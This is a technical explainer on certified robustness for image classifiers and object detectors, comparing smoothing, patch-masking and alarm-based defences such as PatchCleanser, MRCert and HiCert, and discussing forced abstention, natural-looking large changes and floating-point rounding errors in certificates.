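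Certificates have covered object detectors since 2020, when median smoothing extended the 2019 theorem of Cohen and colleagues to them, but the guarantees are much weaker than those for classifiers. PatchCleanser certifies the correct label for 62 percent of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2 percent of the image, wherever the patch is placed. ObjectSeeker with YOLOR certifies 18 percent of VOC objects against a patch covering 1 percent of the image, and it guarantees only that a box with the right label will overlap each of those objects at least partly.

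## What does a certificate promise for an image met in use?

Defenders measure certified accuracy on clean images with correct labels. A classifier in use receives unlabelled images that an attacker may already have changed. The certificate's guarantee for such an image depends on the defence.

### Certifying without a label

A smoothing certificate requires only the received image. The CERTIFY algorithm of Cohen and colleagues returns a label and a radius R around that image within which the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant. If an attacker changed the clean original by less than R, the original lies within that radius, so both images get the same label.

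The certificate guarantees that the attack did not change the classifier's label, but that label may still be wrong. The defender also has to assume a limit on how much the attacker changed the image, because the defender can't tell this from the received image.

An attack can shrink the certified radius. If the clean picture has radius R and the attacker moves it by r, Φ⁻¹ of the winning label's share falls by at most r/σ, so the attacked picture has a radius of at least R − r. That radius is guaranteed to cover the original picture only if R > 2r. With σ = 0.5, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues has 46 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 37 percent at radius 1. It therefore labels at least 46 percent of pictures correctly under changes of up to 0.5. The defender can count on proving from the attacked picture that the label is unchanged for only 37 percent, and sampling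 error lowers that figure slightly.

Computing PatchCleanser's certificate requires the clean picture and its true label. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee the result for individual pictures in use. Their 62.1 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet is a rate over a test set. If an attacker put a patch covering 2 percent of the image on each of 1,000 similar pictures, the system would on average label at least 621 correctly, but the defender couldn't tell which ones. With 50,000 test pictures, the sampling error in this rate is less than half a percentage point, so the larger risk is that the pictures in use differ from the test set.

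### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

Column voting can certify a received picture from its vote counts alone. With 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, the top class must lead by more than 100 votes, because the patch can reduce the lead by up to 100. The clean picture needs a lead of more than 200 votes to ensure that every attacked version can still be certified, just as smoothing needs twice the radius.

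PatchCleanser's test can't certify a picture on which a patch has fooled the classifier, but MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, can do so with extra masks. It assumes that the received picture is either clean or has one patch of at most the expected size. The certificate must cover every picture that one more patch could produce, which includes the clean original and pictures with two patches. MRCert chooses a label as follows:

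1. If the prediction for the unmasked picture stays the same under every pair of masks, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose prediction stays the same when any two more masks are added, and return that prediction.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose joint prediction stays the same when any two more are added, and return that.
4. If all this fails, return the prediction for the unmasked picture.

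The result is certified if the unmasked prediction stays the same under any three masks, which is the usual case for a clean picture. It is also certified if the prediction under some single mask stays the same when any three more masks are added, which is the usual case for a patched picture.

To see why the condition on m is enough, let L be the label under m, and suppose the attacker adds another patch that a mask m* hides. Under m and m* together, the new picture is identical to the old one, so it gets the label L and keeps it under any two more masks. Step 1 can return only L, because m and m* are one of the pairs it tests. Steps 2 and 3 can also return only L, because m and m* could be the two masks they add. If steps 1 and 2 find nothing, step 3 succeeds with m and m*, so the procedure never reaches step 4.

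The table compares MRCert on ImageNet with PatchCURE and a voting defence that uses the same kind of transformer. The last column counts clean images that still get the right label and a certificate no matter which single patch is applied.

| Defence | Patch width (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified when clean (%) | Certified after any one-patch attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
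| PatchCURE | 16 | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| Voting | 32 | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| PatchCURE | 32 | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

Against 32-pixel patches, MRCert certifies slightly fewer clean pictures than voting, but its clean accuracy is ten points higher. Clean accuracy matters because the certificate only guarantees that the received picture gets the same label the defence would give the clean one. If the defence mislabels the clean picture, an attacked version can get the same wrong label with a valid certificate.

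Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 random ImageNet pictures. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended classifier got every picture wrong. PatchCURE labelled 62.2 percent correctly but could certify none of them. MRCert labelled 49.0 percent correctly and certified 24.8 percent. MRCert was therefore 13 points less accurate than PatchCURE under this attack, but about half of its correct labels were certified as safe to rely on. With 16-pixel patches, MRCert certified the right label for 35.1 percent of the pictures that the undefended classifier got wrong.

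Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

A system that can raise an attack alarm is easier to certify than one that must always return the right label, because its guarantee is weaker. For every attacked version of a certified image, the system either returns the right label or raises the alarm.

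Minority Reports moves a mask across the picture, compares the predictions, and flags an attack if a minority of them differ from the rest. An attack goes unnoticed only if every masked copy gets the same wrong label. This can't happen if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every mask, because one of the masks hides the patch and that copy gets the correct label. With 36 masks, this certificate requires 36 correct predictions, compared with 666 for PatchCleanser. Every picture that meets PatchCleanser's condition also meets this one.

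Xiang and colleagues ran both defences on ImageNet with the same masks and a 2 percent patch. Minority Reports, which gives the weaker guarantee, certified up to 74.3 percent of pictures, compared with about 62 percent for PatchCleanser. But its false alarms lower clean accuracy, and reducing them means certifying fewer pictures. At PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84 percent, Minority Reports certified only about 60 percent.

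### Certifying pictures whose masked copies disagree

Minority Reports cannot certify a clean image if even one mask changes its label. For example, masking part of a 50 km/h sign may make the classifier return "100". An attacker can put the patch under that mask and try to make the other masked copies return "100" as well. If this works, all the predictions agree and the defense raises no alarm.

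*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced HiCert, which also uses the network's confidence in each prediction. HiCert gives a warning unless every masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked picture, with a confidence of at least τ. A clean picture has a certificate if the network's confidence is below τ for every masked copy it labels wrongly.

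The proof again uses the mask that hides the patch. With this mask, the attacked picture and the clean picture give the same masked copy, so the attacker cannot change the copy's label or confidence. If the copy gets the right label, it disagrees with any wrong label for the attacked picture, which triggers the alarm. If it gets a wrong label, its confidence is below τ, which also triggers the alarm.

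The next table gives results on ImageNet for a 32-pixel patch. The undefended classifier labels 82.5 percent of clean pictures correctly.

| Confidence threshold τ | Certified accuracy (%) | False alarms among correctly classified clean pictures (%) | Clean pictures with the right label and no alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence check | 69.3 | 16.0 | 69.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 25.6 | 61.4 |
| 0.7 | 81.2 | 37.6 | 51.5 |
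| 0.8 | 82.0 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| 0.9 | 82.4 | 83.4 | 13.7 |

Zhou and colleagues report 82.5 percent as HiCert's clean accuracy because they leave alarms out of that measure. The last column compares more fairly with PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of 83.9 percent. At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every picture the classifier gets right, but it gives a usable correct answer for only 42.4 percent of clean pictures. At τ = 1, it would certify everything by always raising the alarm, so an alarm's certified accuracy means little without its false alarm rate.

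HiCert raises an alarm on about 57 percent of all clean pictures at τ = 0.8, including those the classifier gets wrong. If one picture in 1,000 carried a patch, almost every alarm would be false. It could still be useful where people can check the flagged pictures. Zhou and colleagues suggest security checkpoints, where staff could spend less time on people and items that raise no alarm. On clean pictures without an alarm, the label was right 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.3 percent without the confidence check.

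HiCert can also protect pictures that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. For example, a classifier may mistake a cliff warning for a sign that lifts the speed limit, and the system may raise an alarm. An attacker could then add a patch that prevents the alarm but keeps the wrong label. Of the 8,751 ImageNet pictures that the classifier mislabeled, only one was labeled correctly under every mask, so a system without the confidence check could certify only that one. At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies about two thirds of the 8,751, which guarantees an alarm for each certified picture and for every patched version of it that gets a wrong label.

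When Zhou and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers, HiCert with τ = 0.8 detected every harmful version they produced for 94 percent of the images, compared with 67.2 percent for the alarm without a confidence check. On German traffic signs, the confidence check raised certified accuracy from 74.3 to 91.7 percent.

Like PatchCleanser's certificate, these certificates apply to clean, labelled images. If an image met in use raises no alarm, its predicted label may still be wrong, because the clean original may not have had a certificate.

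### Forcing the system to refuse

An attacker who can't get a wrong label past the alarm can still set it off by putting a patch in every picture, and the system may then never return a label. Xiang and colleagues point out that this is a serious problem for a driverless car with no human to take over. PatchCleanser avoids this problem by always returning a label.

Smoothing has a similar weakness. PREDICT, the faster of the two sampling algorithms, abstains unless one label has a clear lead. Near the edge of the certified ball, the theorem guarantees the right label only slightly more than half of the votes. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker who can make the vote this close can make PREDICT abstain most of the time.

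They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the right label keeps a larger share of the votes. The half-space argument gives this radius directly. The label keeps a share of at least q within

σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

For example, with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the ordinary radius is 1.16. If PREDICT uses 10,000 noisy copies, a label with a true share of 53.2 percent passes PREDICT's test about 99.9 percent of the time, even if all the other votes go to one rival. The radius that also rules out forced abstention is then 1.12. With 100 copies, the label needs a share of about 80 percent to pass as often, and this radius falls to 0.74. Using fewer copies makes PREDICT faster but also makes it much easier to force an abstention.

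### Large changes that look natural

A large certified radius is not evidence that nobody has tampered with a picture. In *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein altered pictures so that they still looked natural to people, but certified classifiers gave them the wrong label with a large certified radius. The changes were larger than the threat model allows, so the theorems still hold. The wrong label is constant within the certified radius of the altered picture, but the original lies outside that radius.

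Distance in pixel values is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Subtracting 0.1 from every value of a 224-by-224 colour picture makes it look only slightly darker to a person, but the change has an l2 norm of 38.8, about thirteen times the largest radius in the ImageNet table of Cohen and colleagues.

One remedy is to certify the kind of change that matters. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) does this for changes such as rotations. For brightness, the defender can draw one random amount for each copy and add it to all the pixel values, instead of adding separate noise to each. If this amount has standard deviation 0.2 and one label wins 90 percent of the copies, the usual formula certifies any uniform change in brightness of up to 0.26. The calculation assumes that two changes in brightness add up exactly,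 which fails when values reach black or white. Rotations raise a similar problem, because rotating a digital picture twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by the total angle, and the proof has to allow for that difference. A certificate for brightness gives no protection against rotation, so the defender has to decide in advance which changes to cover.

Patch certificates also depend on how the scene is turned into the network's input. A sticker can cast a shadow beyond its edge. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression processes pixels in blocks, so both can spread the sticker's effect outwards. The defender therefore has to choose masks that cover the whole affected area.

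### Rounding errors

The proofs treat pixel values and network outputs as real numbers, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits. In this format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Such rounding errors are usually harmless, but a network adds up millions of products, and a certificate may depend on a very small margin.

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that verifiers that ignore rounding can approve false claims of robustness. The fix is to account for rounding in both the verifier and the network, for instance by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the computed range always contains the true one. Numerical error also matters for the semidefinite certificates of Raghunathan and colleagues, which depend on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.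 If a solver underestimates this eigenvalue, the certificate's bound may be too low, so the defender has to add a bound on the solver's error.

Rounding affects smoothing too. The theorem assumes that the noise has the same distribution around every picture, but rounding the noisy values makes the distribution depend slightly on the picture. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), Voráček and Hein constructed false certificates that result from this rounding and proposed a version of smoothing that accounts for the limited precision and takes about as long as the usual method.

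PatchCleanser compares only labels, so its proof doesn't depend on a numerical margin, but the proof assumes that the classifier always gives the same label to the same picture. Some graphics card software adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which could change the label when two labels are nearly tied. The defender can avoid this by using the same deterministic settings for certification and prediction. Gaussian smoothing doesn't need this precaution, because its theorem also holds for a base classifier with random outputs.

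### Evidence from deployed systems

There is little public evidence that anyone relies on certified defences in a working product. Xiang and colleagues argue that PatchCleanser's high clean accuracy could encourage deployment, and Zhou and colleagues describe possible uses for HiCert, but both groups report tests on public datasets. Salman, Sun and colleagues' 2020 test on four commercial image-labelling services was closer to real use, but it shows only that a customer could add the defence, not that the companies had adopted it.
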